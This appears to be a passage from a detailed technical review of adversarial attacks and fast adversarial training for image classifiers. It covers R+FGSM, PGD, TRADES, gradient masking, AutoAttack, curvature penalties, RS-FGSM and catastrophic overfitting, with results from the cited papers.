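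Plain FGSM perturbations were the strongest in the transfer tests of ensemble adversarial training, so an attacker without access to the model is better off using them. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker who can submit images and see the model's confidence in each class can still use R+FGSM, by changing one value in the image at a time to estimate the gradient. This takes at least one query per value, or more than 3,000 for a CIFAR-10 image, and does not work if the model returns only a label.

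### Training on R+FGSM

If the random step gets past the bend, training on R+FGSM perturbations might prevent the bend from forming. Tramèr and colleagues tested this by training network A on MNIST for 100 passes over the data. The network classified more than 90% of R+FGSM images correctly, but only 18.0% of images perturbed by a 20-step PGD attack.

The large gap resembles the one that FGSM training leaves. The random step changes where the attack computes its gradient, but that gradient still depends on the network's parameters. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the gradient less useful to the attack at the random corners as well as at the image.

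Training on R+FGSM did not find a robust solution for MNIST, although a simple one exists. Most MNIST pixels are so close to black or white that rounding them removes most perturbations. On average, over 80% of the pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8, so a change of up to 0.3 can alter at most 6% of the rounded pixels. Tramèr and colleagues put a rounding step in front of an ordinary network and measured an error rate of at most 11.4% under a white-box iterated attack.

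The 18.0% figure comes from a single network, and later runs varied widely. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, repeated R+FGSM training on MNIST with ten random seeds. Robust accuracy averaged 34.58%, with a standard deviation of 36.06 percentage points. Given that mean and standard deviation, at least one run must have exceeded 68% and at least one must have ended below 17%. R+FGSM training can therefore produce considerable robustness, but not reliably. In another of their MNIST experiments, PGD training gave 89.90% accuracy at the same budget.

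Wong and colleagues suspected that the perturbations were too uniform. At α = ε/2, each value changes by −ε, 0 or +ε, so the network never trains on changes in between. They obtained much more consistent results with RS-FGSM, which draws the starting point from the whole budget and takes a larger gradient step. However, *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) returned to random starting changes of plus or minus ε/2 and, with a suitable step size, reported robustness comparable to that from starting points that take more memory to store.

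Training on perturbations from another network did not solve the problem either. In *Simultaneous Adversarial Training*, Liao (2018) trained two networks to sort photographs of faces into eight age groups, each using R+Step-LL perturbations computed on the other. Afterwards, the networks correctly classified 52.40% and 43.25% of the faces perturbed on the other network, not far below their 56.29% and 51.77% on unaltered faces. Against perturbations from their own gradients, their accuracy rose only from 4.30% to 7.22% and from 8.79% to 12.56%.

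### Different attacks under the same name

Later papers and software use the name R+FGSM for attacks that differ from the one of 2017. Kim (2020), in *Torchattacks*, a library of attacks for the machine-learning framework PyTorch, begins with the same random step but can repeat the gradient step:

1. Start from x + α·sign(noise).
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by ε − α in the direction of its sign.
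3. Clip every value to within ε of the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the chosen number of rounds.

With one round, this is the original attack, and clipping to the budget has no effect. But the example in Kim's documentation uses two rounds, with ε = 8/255 and α = 4/255, so it is a multi-step attack.

The difference is considerable even on a linear loss. If a value's random change has the same sign as the gradient, the value is 8/255 from its original level after the first round, and clipping keeps it there. If the signs are opposite, the value returns to its original level in the first round and moves 4/255 in the second. The average gain is 75% of FGSM's, compared with 50% for the original attack. On a nonlinear loss, the additional gradient can also correct the direction. Error rates from this example are not comparable with the 2017 R+FGSM figures.

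The parameter α can also confuse users. Kim's documentation calls it a step size, as it does for PGD, but in this attack α sets the size of the random step, and the gradient step is ε − α. With ε = 8/255, a user who reduces α from 4/255 to 2/255 to take smaller gradient steps will instead increase them from 4/255 to 6/255.

Other versions change the formula. *Implicit Generative Modeling of Random Noise during Training improves Adversarial Robustness* (Panda and Roy, 2019) defines a variant that takes a full gradient step of ε after the random step. Without clipping, a value can then change by as much as ε + α, so the attack may exceed its stated budget. On a linear loss, the random step no longer reduces the average gain, which is the same as that of FGSM.

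Liao's printed formula for R+Step-LL uses the true label and adds the gradient step, which is the definition of R+FGSM. Before the joint training, whichever version Liao ran at 16/256 reduced the accuracy of one face classifier from 56.73% to 4.30% and the other from 59.08% to 8.79%, well below the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight groups. Liao did not report the same attack without the random step, so the random step's contribution cannot be determined from these results.

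## Random starts with many steps, and tests for misleading gradients (2017 to 2019)

R+FGSM computes only one gradient, so it cannot correct for a bad random step. In June 2017, a month after R+FGSM appeared, Mądry and colleagues combined a random start with many gradient steps. Their attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), is the basic iterative method of 2016 started from a uniformly random point in the box of size ε around the image. The projection is the clipping after each small sign step, which moves any value outside the budget back to its edge.

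Mądry and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against attacks with 7 steps of 2 brightness levels each, within a budget of 8 levels, and tested them against attacks with up to 20 steps. On MNIST, with ε = 0.3, they trained against attacks with 40 steps of 0.01.

### What the random start does in PGD

On a linear loss, R+FGSM with α = ε/2 loses half of FGSM's gain. PGD loses much less, because its later steps can undo an unlucky start. In the CIFAR-10 training attack, seven steps can move a pixel value by 14 levels, and the allowed range is 16 levels wide. Only the one value in eight that starts within 2 levels of the wrong edge fails to reach the correct one. The average gain is therefore 98% of FGSM's, rising to 100% with 20 steps. For the 40-step attack used on MNIST, it is 89%.

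R+FGSM computes only one gradient, so its random step has to move past any sharp curvature in the loss near the image first. PGD can correct its direction after every step, so its random start mainly adds variety. An attacker can run PGD several times and keep the result that is worst for the network on each image. In training, each image gets a new random start every time it comes up, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in using several starts per batch.

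### A hundred thousand restarts

To test how much the result depends on the starting point, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers. The paper shows this in histograms but gives no figure for the spread. The final losses were much lower in PGD-trained networks than in ordinary ones.

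The end points were far apart, at about the same distance as two random points in the box. For CIFAR-10, that distance is about 1.42 in Euclidean norm, compared with 1.74 for the longest perturbation allowed. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some successful perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image. So the loss has many separate peaks of similar height, and PGD climbs one of them wherever it starts.

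Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much higher maxima than PGD does, and that a network trained to resist PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. They conceded that isolated higher maxima could exist. Small differences in loss also matter for images close to the decision boundary. Their PGD-trained MNIST network classified 93.2% of images correctly against a 40-step attack from one start, and 90.4% when the attack had 20 starts.

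A larger weakness is that the experiment used only the cross-entropy loss. Restarting an attack on one loss a hundred thousand times would not reveal that another loss works better. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and measured 56.32% accuracy under a 20-step attack. They then tried raising the score of each wrong class in turn relative to the correct one, and counted an image as broken if any of these attempts succeeded. Accuracy fell to 46.89%.

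### FGSM-trained networks under PGD

Mądry and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks against FGSM and attacked them with PGD at the same budget of 8 levels. These are the accuracies:

| Network and training | Unaltered | FGSM | FGSM after a random step | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 19.6% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 55.9% | 43.7% |
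| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 60.3% | 45.8% |

Both FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on images altered by FGSM than on unaltered images, which Mądry and colleagues attributed to label leaking. Both networks failed completely under PGD.

The random step strengthened FGSM against the ordinary networks and weakened it against the PGD-trained ones, as one would expect when the loss is nearly linear. It made almost no difference against the FGSM-trained networks, although in Tramèr and colleagues' experiments it had exposed the weakness of most networks trained this way. Mądry and colleagues describe their random step only as small, so it may have been too small to leave the region around the input where the loss curves sharply. Whatever the reason, a network can score 95.0% on this test and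 have no robustness.

Attacks made on one network and tested on another revealed more. FGSM perturbations from a separately trained ordinary network cut the simple FGSM-trained network's accuracy to 64.2%. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD on one wide FGSM-trained network, a second, trained from a different initialisation, misclassified every resulting image. The two networks shared weaknesses that a single-gradient attack could not expose in either.

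### When the gradient at the image is exactly zero

A random start can also be necessary for a reason unrelated to bends. Some methods attack the difference between the predictions at x and at x + d, instead of the loss for the correct label. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, measured this difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(d) = Σ pᵢ(x)·log[pᵢ(x) / pᵢ(x + d)],

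where pᵢ is the probability of class i and the sum runs over all classes. The divergence is zero if the two predictions agree and positive otherwise. Its gradient with respect to d is

∇D(d) = −Σ pᵢ(x)·∇pᵢ(x + d) / pᵢ(x + d),

∇D(0) = −Σ ∇pᵢ(x) = −∇[Σ pᵢ(x)] = −∇1 = 0.

At d = 0 the two probabilities in each term cancel, and the class probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient is zero for every smooth network and every image, however vulnerable the network is. A sign step starting from the image would therefore leave the image unchanged.

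Close to the image, D(d) is approximately ½dᵀHd, where H now holds the second derivatives of D. The best perturbation of a given Euclidean length lies along the direction in which dᵀHd is largest. Miyato and colleagues approximate it by drawing a random direction r of length 1, computing the gradient at x + 0.000001·r, and rescaling it to length ε. The gradient there is proportional to Hr, so this is one round of power iteration, which multiplies a vector by a matrix to turn it towards the matrix's dominant direction.

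Suppose two pixels have second derivatives of 9 and 1 and don't interact. A random direction of (0.6, 0.8) reaches 43% of the largest possible divergence. Multiplying it by H gives (5.4, 0.8), which reaches 98% after rescaling. With thousands of pixels, one round of multiplying and rescaling can leave a larger error, but Miyato and colleagues gained little from more rounds.

The random displacement only has to make the gradient nonzero. It is a millionth of a unit long, far too short to get past any curvature in the loss that matters to an attacker. The attack needs no label, so the true label cannot leak into the perturbation, and the method can train on unlabelled images, which was its main purpose. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, test error was 14.87%, compared with 18.56% when the perturbations were purely random. Training took at most three times as much computation as usual.

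Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, used the same kind of objective for robustness. Their method, TRADES, minimises

L(θ, x, y) + (1/λ)·[maximum over allowed d of the divergence between the predictions at x and x + d].

The first term rewards accuracy on unaltered images, the second penalises predictions that change within the budget, and the constant 1/λ sets the balance between them. Zhang and colleagues write the divergence as a cross-entropy between the two predictions, while *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses a KL divergence. These two forms differ by an amount that does not depend on d, so both have a zero gradient at d = 0.

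TRADES therefore adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level, before it takes ten sign steps of 0.007. The first gradient is tiny, but the sign function ignores its size, so the first step is as long as the others. With 1/λ = 6, a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES classified 84.92% of unaltered images correctly and 56.61% under 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 47.04% under the same attack. Qin and colleagues later measured 52.5% for TRADES under their strongest attack.

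### Signs that a gradient is misleading

By 2018, researchers claimed that many defences could withstand multi-step attacks too. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient unusable to attackers, for example by including a step that has no derivative or by randomly changing the input.

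Athalye and colleagues worked around each obstacle. When computing the gradient, they replaced the step that had no derivative with a smooth approximation, and they averaged gradients over many random draws. These methods broke six defences completely and one partly. The four that had claimed robustness on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 had accuracies between 0% and 9% when used on their own. The two defences that did not depend on broken gradients were PGD training, with 47% accuracy, and cascade adversarial training, with 15% at a budget of 0.015.

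They also collected warning signs for anyone testing a defence:

| Observation | What it implies |
|---|---|
| A single-step attack causes more errors than a multi-step one | The multi-step attack is probably stuck at a low peak of the loss |
| A black-box attack causes more errors than a white-box one | Damaging perturbations exist, but the model's gradient does not lead to them |
| An attack with no budget limit fails on some images | The attack is at fault, because an unlimited attacker can turn the image into anything |
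| Random sampling of 100,000 or more points finds errors where a gradient attack finds none | The gradient attack misses perturbations that are easy to find |
| A much larger budget causes no more errors | The attack wastes the extra budget |

Mądry and colleagues give an example where the attack must have been too weak. An earlier defence paper reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.7, but an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey.

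Kurakin and colleagues' trained Inception v3 shows two of the signs. It made more errors on perturbations computed from other networks than on those computed from itself, and its accuracy under Step-LL hardly changed between budgets of 2 and 16. Iterated attacks broke it easily, so it does not show the first sign, and neither do the FGSM-trained networks in the CIFAR-10 table. The first sign appears when masking defeats multi-step attacks, but not when it defeats only single-step ones. To detect masking of the second kind, a tester has to run a strong multi-step attack and disregard the single-step result. Athalye and colleagues caution that the signs may not cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them can still be masking its gradient.

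### AutoAttack replaces single-step tests

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed PGD's weaknesses to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of that loss vanishes when a network gives the correct label a probability near 1. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 pushes that probability even closer to 1 without changing the predicted label. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little effect. Dividing the scores by a constant made the same attack much stronger.

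They designed AutoAttack to need no tuning. It combines four attacks:

- A version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss that sets its own step size. The first steps have size 2ε. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and it then continues from the best point so far.
- The same procedure on a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
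- FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- Square Attack, which submits up to 5,000 altered images and uses no gradient, so a misleading gradient cannot stop it.

In its basic form, the scale-free loss is the highest score among the other classes minus the correct class's score, divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores overall. If the first class is correct, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a loss of −0.5, and so do scores of 200, 100 and 0. With the larger scores, the cross-entropy gradient is zero to within 32-bit precision.

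Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. In the same tests, ordinary PGD sometimes beat the self-adjusting version, mainly on models with masked gradients. Steps as large as 2ε worked best on those models, and a step that long can get past a bend in the loss surface, as a random step can.

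AutoAttack was proposed as the minimum test for any new defence, and RobustBench made it the standard. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports more than 120 defended models on the RobustBench leaderboard, which lists the best known result for each model beside AutoAttack's.

### Penalising curvature

If curvature in the loss makes a single gradient step fail, one can also train the network to reduce that curvature. An attacker gains little from extra steps when the loss is nearly linear. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* first measured how adversarial training affects curvature. A CIFAR-10 network had 38.0% accuracy under FGSM at 4/255 and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After 20 more epochs of training with DeepFool perturbations, its accuracy was 61.0% and 56.9% respectively, and the curvature was far lower.

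The remaining curvature lay mostly along the gradient. Its cosine with the direction of greatest curvature was 0.43 before this training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction. The paper's method, CURE, therefore penalises curvature only along the sign direction. It adds a constant times

|∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)|²

to the ordinary loss, where z is sign(g) scaled to length 1 and h is a fixed distance. Because the penalty compares gradients at two separate points, it also responds to kinks in a ReLU network.

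FGSM training uses the same direction as CURE but measures only the loss at the end of the step. In the earlier example with one brightness value, the robust and degenerate networks both have a loss of 0.08 at that point. The robust network's slope is 1 throughout, so its CURE penalty is zero. The degenerate network's slope falls from 40 at the image to about −7 beyond the peak, which gives a penalty of about 2,200 before weighting.

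CURE's penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong training attack takes about ten, and the method fine-tunes an existing network for 20 passes over the data. In 2018, a wide network trained with CURE had 41.4% accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.8% for PGD training. Increasing the attack to 100 steps lowered CURE's accuracy to 41.1%. A gradient-free attack was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%, so there was no sign of gradient masking. Qin and colleagues' strongest attack later reduced the published CURE network's accuracy to 37.57%.

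### Penalising the error of the straight line

Qin and colleagues measured departures from linearity directly, by the largest error that the straight-line approximation makes anywhere in the budget:

γ = maximum over allowed δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ|.

γ was around 10 in CIFAR-10 networks trained with one or two steps of PGD, and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more. In the one-value example, γ is zero for the robust network. For the degenerate network, the straight line falls by 1.2 at δ = −0.03 while the loss rises by 2.95, so γ is at least 4.15.

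The definition of γ gives a bound on the damage from any allowed perturbation:

|L(x + δ) − L(x)| ≤ |g·δ| + γ.

Their method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), searches for the δ where the linear approximation of the loss has the largest error, then adds weighted penalties on that error, γ, and on |g·δ|. As in TRADES, the inner search has to start away from the image, because the gradient of L(x + δ) − L(x) − g·δ at δ = 0 is g − g = 0.

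The search needs far fewer steps than PGD training does. On ImageNet, Qin and colleagues reported a fivefold speed-up on 128 of Google's TPU chip cores, and 47% accuracy at 4/255, which they described as the best result at the time. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they compared four methods with the same network and a smooth activation function in place of ReLU:

| Training | Unaltered | 20-step attack | Strongest attack |
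|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 85.27% | 57.94% | 49.79% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 49.41% | 45.51% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 53.03% | 50.53% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 56.44% | 52.81% |

PGD training came first under the weaker attack and third under the strongest. LLR lost 3.6 percentage points between the two attacks and PGD training lost 8.2, which supports the claim that a stronger attack gains less when the loss is closer to linear. But TRADES lost only 2.5 without any explicit penalty on curvature. These results are from 2019, and RobustBench now lists much more robust CIFAR-10 models.

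Later papers used both kinds of penalty. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises the straight-line error to prevent catastrophic overfitting, as GradAlign had done in 2020 by comparing gradients at nearby points. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalises an upper bound on the curvature of the whole network, aiming to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label.

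## Random starts enter single-step training (2020)

By 2019, researchers who wanted a robust network had to run many gradient steps on each batch or penalise curvature, and both took longer than a single FGSM step. In January 2020, Wong and colleagues reported that one gradient per image was enough if each perturbation started from a random point in the box. This was unexpected because Tramèr and colleagues had trained on R+FGSM in 2017 and measured only 18.0% accuracy under PGD.

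### A random start and a long step

Later papers call the method RS-FGSM. For each batch, it works as follows:

1. Draw a change δ uniformly between −ε and ε for every pixel value.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + δ and add 1.25ε to each change if the slope is positive, or subtract 1.25ε if it is negative.
3. Clip every change to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Update the parameters to lower the loss at x + δ.

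Suppose ε is 8 brightness levels, so the step is 10, and a pixel with value 100 has a positive slope. If the random start moves the value to 95, the step takes it to 105. If the start moves it to 103, the step takes it to 113 and clipping brings it back to 108.

On a linear loss, a step of a·ε from a uniform random start increases the loss on average by a − a²/4 times as much as FGSM does, for any a up to 2. At a = 1.25 that is 86%, compared with 50% for R+FGSM, because the longer step offsets most of the effect of a start in the wrong direction.

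The idea came from "free" adversarial training, which Ali Shafahi and colleagues had proposed in 2019. Their method uses each backward pass both to move the perturbation by a full step of ε and to update the parameters, and it repeats this several times on the same batch. The next batch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous one. That perturbation was computed for different images, so Wong and colleagues saw little reason for it to be a good starting point. They suspected that any start away from the original image would work.

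### Accuracy and training time

To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and attacked it with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. They also used two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition in fast training. One is a learning rate that rises steadily from zero to a maximum and falls back again, and the other is arithmetic with 16-bit numbers. Every row of this table uses the same network and both techniques:

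| Training | Unaltered | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Start from the previous batch's perturbation, step 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 (RS-FGSM) | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free", 8 repeats per batch | 78.38% | 46.18% | 20.9 |
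| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues described RS-FGSM as just as effective as PGD training, but that is true only compared with older published results. Mądry and colleagues' 45.8% was measured on a different network with a weaker attack. With the same network and attack, PGD training was 4.6 percentage points ahead of RS-FGSM.

RS-FGSM reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes, while the original PGD training code took 4,966 minutes, or about three and a half days, on the same hardware. But PGD training with the DAWNBench techniques and the fewer epochs they allow reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, as did the free method. Replacing seven steps with one therefore sped up training by less than a factor of three. Most of the rest of the speed-up came from improvements that also work for PGD training, and from the change of network.

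On ImageNet, RS-FGSM trained a ResNet-50 in 12.1 hours on four graphics cards, while the free method took 52.2 hours. At a budget of 2/255, accuracy under PGD was 43.4% with RS-FGSM and 43.3% with the free method. At 4/255, it was 30.2% and 31.1%. The free method was 3.5 to 5 points more accurate on unaltered images. Some of the time saved came from starting training on smaller versions of the images. The comparison included no PGD-trained network.

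Because the attack used in training was so weak, Wong and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact search that can prove that no perturbation in the box changes a label. Networks trained at ε = 0.3 with RS-FGSM and PGD had verified accuracies of 96.8% and 96.7%, respectively, at ε = 0.1, confirming that they were robust at that budget. The search was too slow at ε = 0.3, where their accuracies under a PGD attack were 88.77% and 89.90%.

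### Catastrophic overfitting

Two of the CIFAR-10 runs ended with no robust accuracy, although both networks did well on unaltered images. Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops to 0% within a couple of epochs, while the network still resists the attack used in training. The network has overfitted to that attack, so PGD succeeds even on the training images, whereas ordinary overfitting is a gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones.

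Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run with FGSM at 8/255. At first, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so a single step raised the loss almost as much as many steps did. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks had ended in much the same state in 2017. Those networks may have been fairly robust earlier in training, but a test at the end could not show this.

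A random start did not rule out the collapse. Wong and colleagues trained networks with step sizes from 1/255 to 16/255, using three random seeds for each. Robust accuracy increased with the step size up to 10/255, but steps longer than 11/255 brought it down to 0%. The step size also determines how many values end up at the edge of the budget:

| Step after the random start | Values that end at the edge | Gain on a linear loss, relative to FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
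|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50% | 75% | 44.01% |
| 10/255 | 62.5% | 86% | 46.06% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 100% | 0.00% |

A step of 16/255 is as wide as the whole allowed range, so it moves every value to the edge of that range, wherever the value starts. The random start then affects the perturbation only by changing where training computes the gradient, and that change alone was not enough to prevent the collapse.

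### Why R+FGSM training had failed

Wong and colleagues tested the uniform start and the longer gradient step separately on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with ten random seeds for each combination. The gains on a linear loss follow from the definitions, and the last column gives the mean and standard deviation:

| Random start | Gradient step | Gain on a linear loss, relative to FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
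| Exactly 0.15 up or down (R+FGSM) | 0.15 | 50% | 34.58% ± 36.06 |
| Exactly 0.15 up or down | 0.30 | 75% | 26.53% ± 32.48 |
| Uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.15 | 44% | 72.92% ± 10.40 |
| Uniform between −0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 | 75% | 86.21% ± 0.75 |

The uniform start made the larger difference. The longer step helped only with the uniform start, where it added 13 points and made the results far more consistent. Attack strength on a linear loss cannot explain this pattern. The third combination is slightly weaker than R+FGSM by that measure, yet it trained much more robust networks. The second and fourth are equally strong, yet their results differ by nearly 60 points.

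The uniform start both allows values in between and reaches twice as far. The experiment did not test uniform noise of at most 0.15, which could have separated the effects of these two changes. The average size of the random change is 0.15 either way, so the in-between values are the likelier cause.

The methods also differ in clipping, since only R+FGSM stays within the budget without it. The MNIST experiment did not test the effect of clipping separately. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) later did so on CIFAR-10 in *Make Some Noise* and found that clipping lowers robustness, so it is unlikely to explain RS-FGSM's success.

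The dataset and budget cannot explain the MNIST results, because they were the same in 2017 and 2020. R+FGSM training might also do worse than RS-FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but neither team reported that experiment. The length of training may matter as well. *Fast adversarial training using FGSM* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2019), the guide to the RS-FGSM code, lists long training with very small learning rates among the causes of collapse. Tramèr and colleagues had trained for 100 epochs, and nobody repeated their run with a shorter schedule.

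### The diversity explanation

Wong and colleagues concluded that training perturbations need to span the whole box, from −ε to ε in each coordinate. A network trained with FGSM or R+FGSM could learn to resist only changes of −ε, 0 or ε. A uniform start also produces the values in between, unless the gradient step is so long that it pushes every change to −ε or ε.

As evidence, they ran PGD on a robust CIFAR-10 network and on a collapsed one and plotted how far it moved each value. In the robust network, most changes were close to the edge of the budget. In the collapsed network, more of them lay between zero and the edge, where FGSM training had never placed an image. This fits the explanation, but a loss that bends sharply inside the box would produce the same pattern, whatever caused the bend.

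Some of their other results are harder to reconcile with the diversity explanation. One run started from the previous batch's perturbation and took steps of exactly ε. If the first perturbation is zero, as in the free method, every later change to a pixel is −ε, 0 or ε, unless the pixel is so close to black or white that the valid range cuts the change short. They attributed R+FGSM's failure to these same values, yet this run reached 42.37%. RS-FGSM doesn't cover the whole box either. Its random start moves a value by at most 8 levels and its step then moves it by 10, so the value always ends at least 2 levels from the original. Later in 2020, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the explanation directly and rejected it.

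### Masked gradients despite the random start

A month after RS-FGSM appeared, Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier (2020) questioned in *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* whether PGD was a sufficient test of it. They also tested with SPSA, an attack that estimates slopes from the network's outputs on randomly altered images, without backpropagation. They used RS-FGSM with a budget of 4/255 to train small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey pictures of clothing. Average accuracy was 83% on unaltered images and 58% under PGD, but only 2% under SPSA.

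Schwinn and colleagues also tried a variant with the same uniform noise, a step of ε and no clipping. On Fashion-MNIST it did no better, with 64% accuracy under PGD and 3% under SPSA. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 0.03, it kept an average accuracy of 50% under whichever attack was stronger. So the masking depended heavily on the data and the network, and a random start did not reliably prevent it.

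Part of the discrepancy may come from their PGD attack. It took 50 steps of ε/25, or 0.16 brightness levels on Fashion-MNIST, while Wong and colleagues used steps of 2 levels and ten restarts. An attack with such short steps can get stuck on a small bump in the loss near the image, and a stronger PGD attack might have broken these networks too. A tester who ran only this PGD attack would have reported 58% robust accuracy for networks that had almost none.

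As a remedy, Schwinn and colleagues put a layer in front of the network to add Gaussian noise to each pixel, in amounts learned during training. With this layer, the RS-FGSM networks had 70% accuracy under PGD and 74% under SPSA on Fashion-MNIST. The noise stays on during testing, so they averaged over 100 random draws when attacking, as Athalye and colleagues had recommended for randomised defences.

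### Early stopping and longer runs

The simplest protection against catastrophic overfitting is early stopping. At the end of each epoch, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images. If accuracy suddenly dropped, they ended the training and kept the network from before the drop. The check takes almost no time, but it would miss masking that also defeats PGD.

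Early stopping also produces less accurate networks than RS-FGSM. It raised the robust accuracy of plain FGSM training from 0% to 38.86%, and that of training with a random start and a 16/255 step to 40.38%, both well below RS-FGSM's 46.06%. Accuracy on unaltered images was only about 71%, compared with about 84% for RS-FGSM. The FGSM run stopped after roughly two thirds of its planned time, when the learning rate was still fairly high, so the network presumably missed the fine adjustments at the end of the schedule.

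RS-FGSM avoided the collapse mainly in short runs. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) trained it on CIFAR-10 with 25 random seeds and a standard 100-epoch schedule, and every run collapsed before epoch 70. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delays the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

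Even successful short runs were less stable than they looked. Li and colleagues measured accuracy every 10 batches instead of once per epoch and saw a 30-epoch run collapse and recover within a few batches. A second run with the same settings collapsed around epoch 26 and never recovered. They concluded that the random start helps by letting the attack find a useful direction again after a collapse.

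To test this, they trained with plain FGSM and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy dropped. Without a random start, the network collapsed several times but recovered each time. Adding the random start made collapses rarer, so it seems to help the network avoid collapse as well as recover from it.

They turned this procedure into an alternative to early stopping. Every 20 batches, training checks accuracy under PGD on a validation batch, and after a drop of more than 10 percentage points it uses ten-step PGD for the next 20 batches. These are the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the same network throughout:

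| Training | Unaltered | PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-FGSM, 30 epochs | 83.41% | 46.14% | 12 |
| RS-FGSM with PGD after each collapse | 83.54% | 48.43% | 28 |
| The same, then PGD for the last few epochs | 83.18% | 53.09% | 41 |
| PGD with early stopping | 83.43% | 51.74% | 166 |

The third method also used a budget of only 4/255 until the switch to PGD. Li and colleagues tested a network against two other kinds of attack just after a recovery, and its accuracy stayed between 38% and 42%, so its robustness was not limited to PGD.

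Early stopping falls further behind multi-step PGD training at larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that RS-FGSM with a step of 1.25ε collapsed on CIFAR-10 once the budget reached 10/255. At 16/255, early stopping preserved 22.24% accuracy under PGD, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD training.

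## Why the random step helped (2020)

Wong and colleagues believed that RS-FGSM works because its training images are spread through the whole box instead of lying at its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested and rejected this explanation later in 2020. They argued that the random start helps mainly because it shortens the perturbations, which keeps them where the loss is closer to linear. Most of their experiments used a ResNet-18 and Wong and colleagues' short training schedule, with five random seeds per setting. They tested robustness with 50 steps of PGD from ten starts.

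### How far the random start extends the budget

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained CIFAR-10 networks at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255 and attacked each one at its own training budget. Plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. RS-FGSM worked up to 9/255, but its robust accuracy fell to 0% at 10/255. Up to 6/255, every method they compared did about equally well, including ten-step PGD training, so the random start helped only from 7/255 to 9/255.

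On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the methods performed equally well only up to a perturbation budget of 4/255. At 8/255, RS-FGSM had a robust accuracy of 0.00%, no better than plain FGSM. "Free" training and two-step PGD training also collapsed, though at larger budgets.

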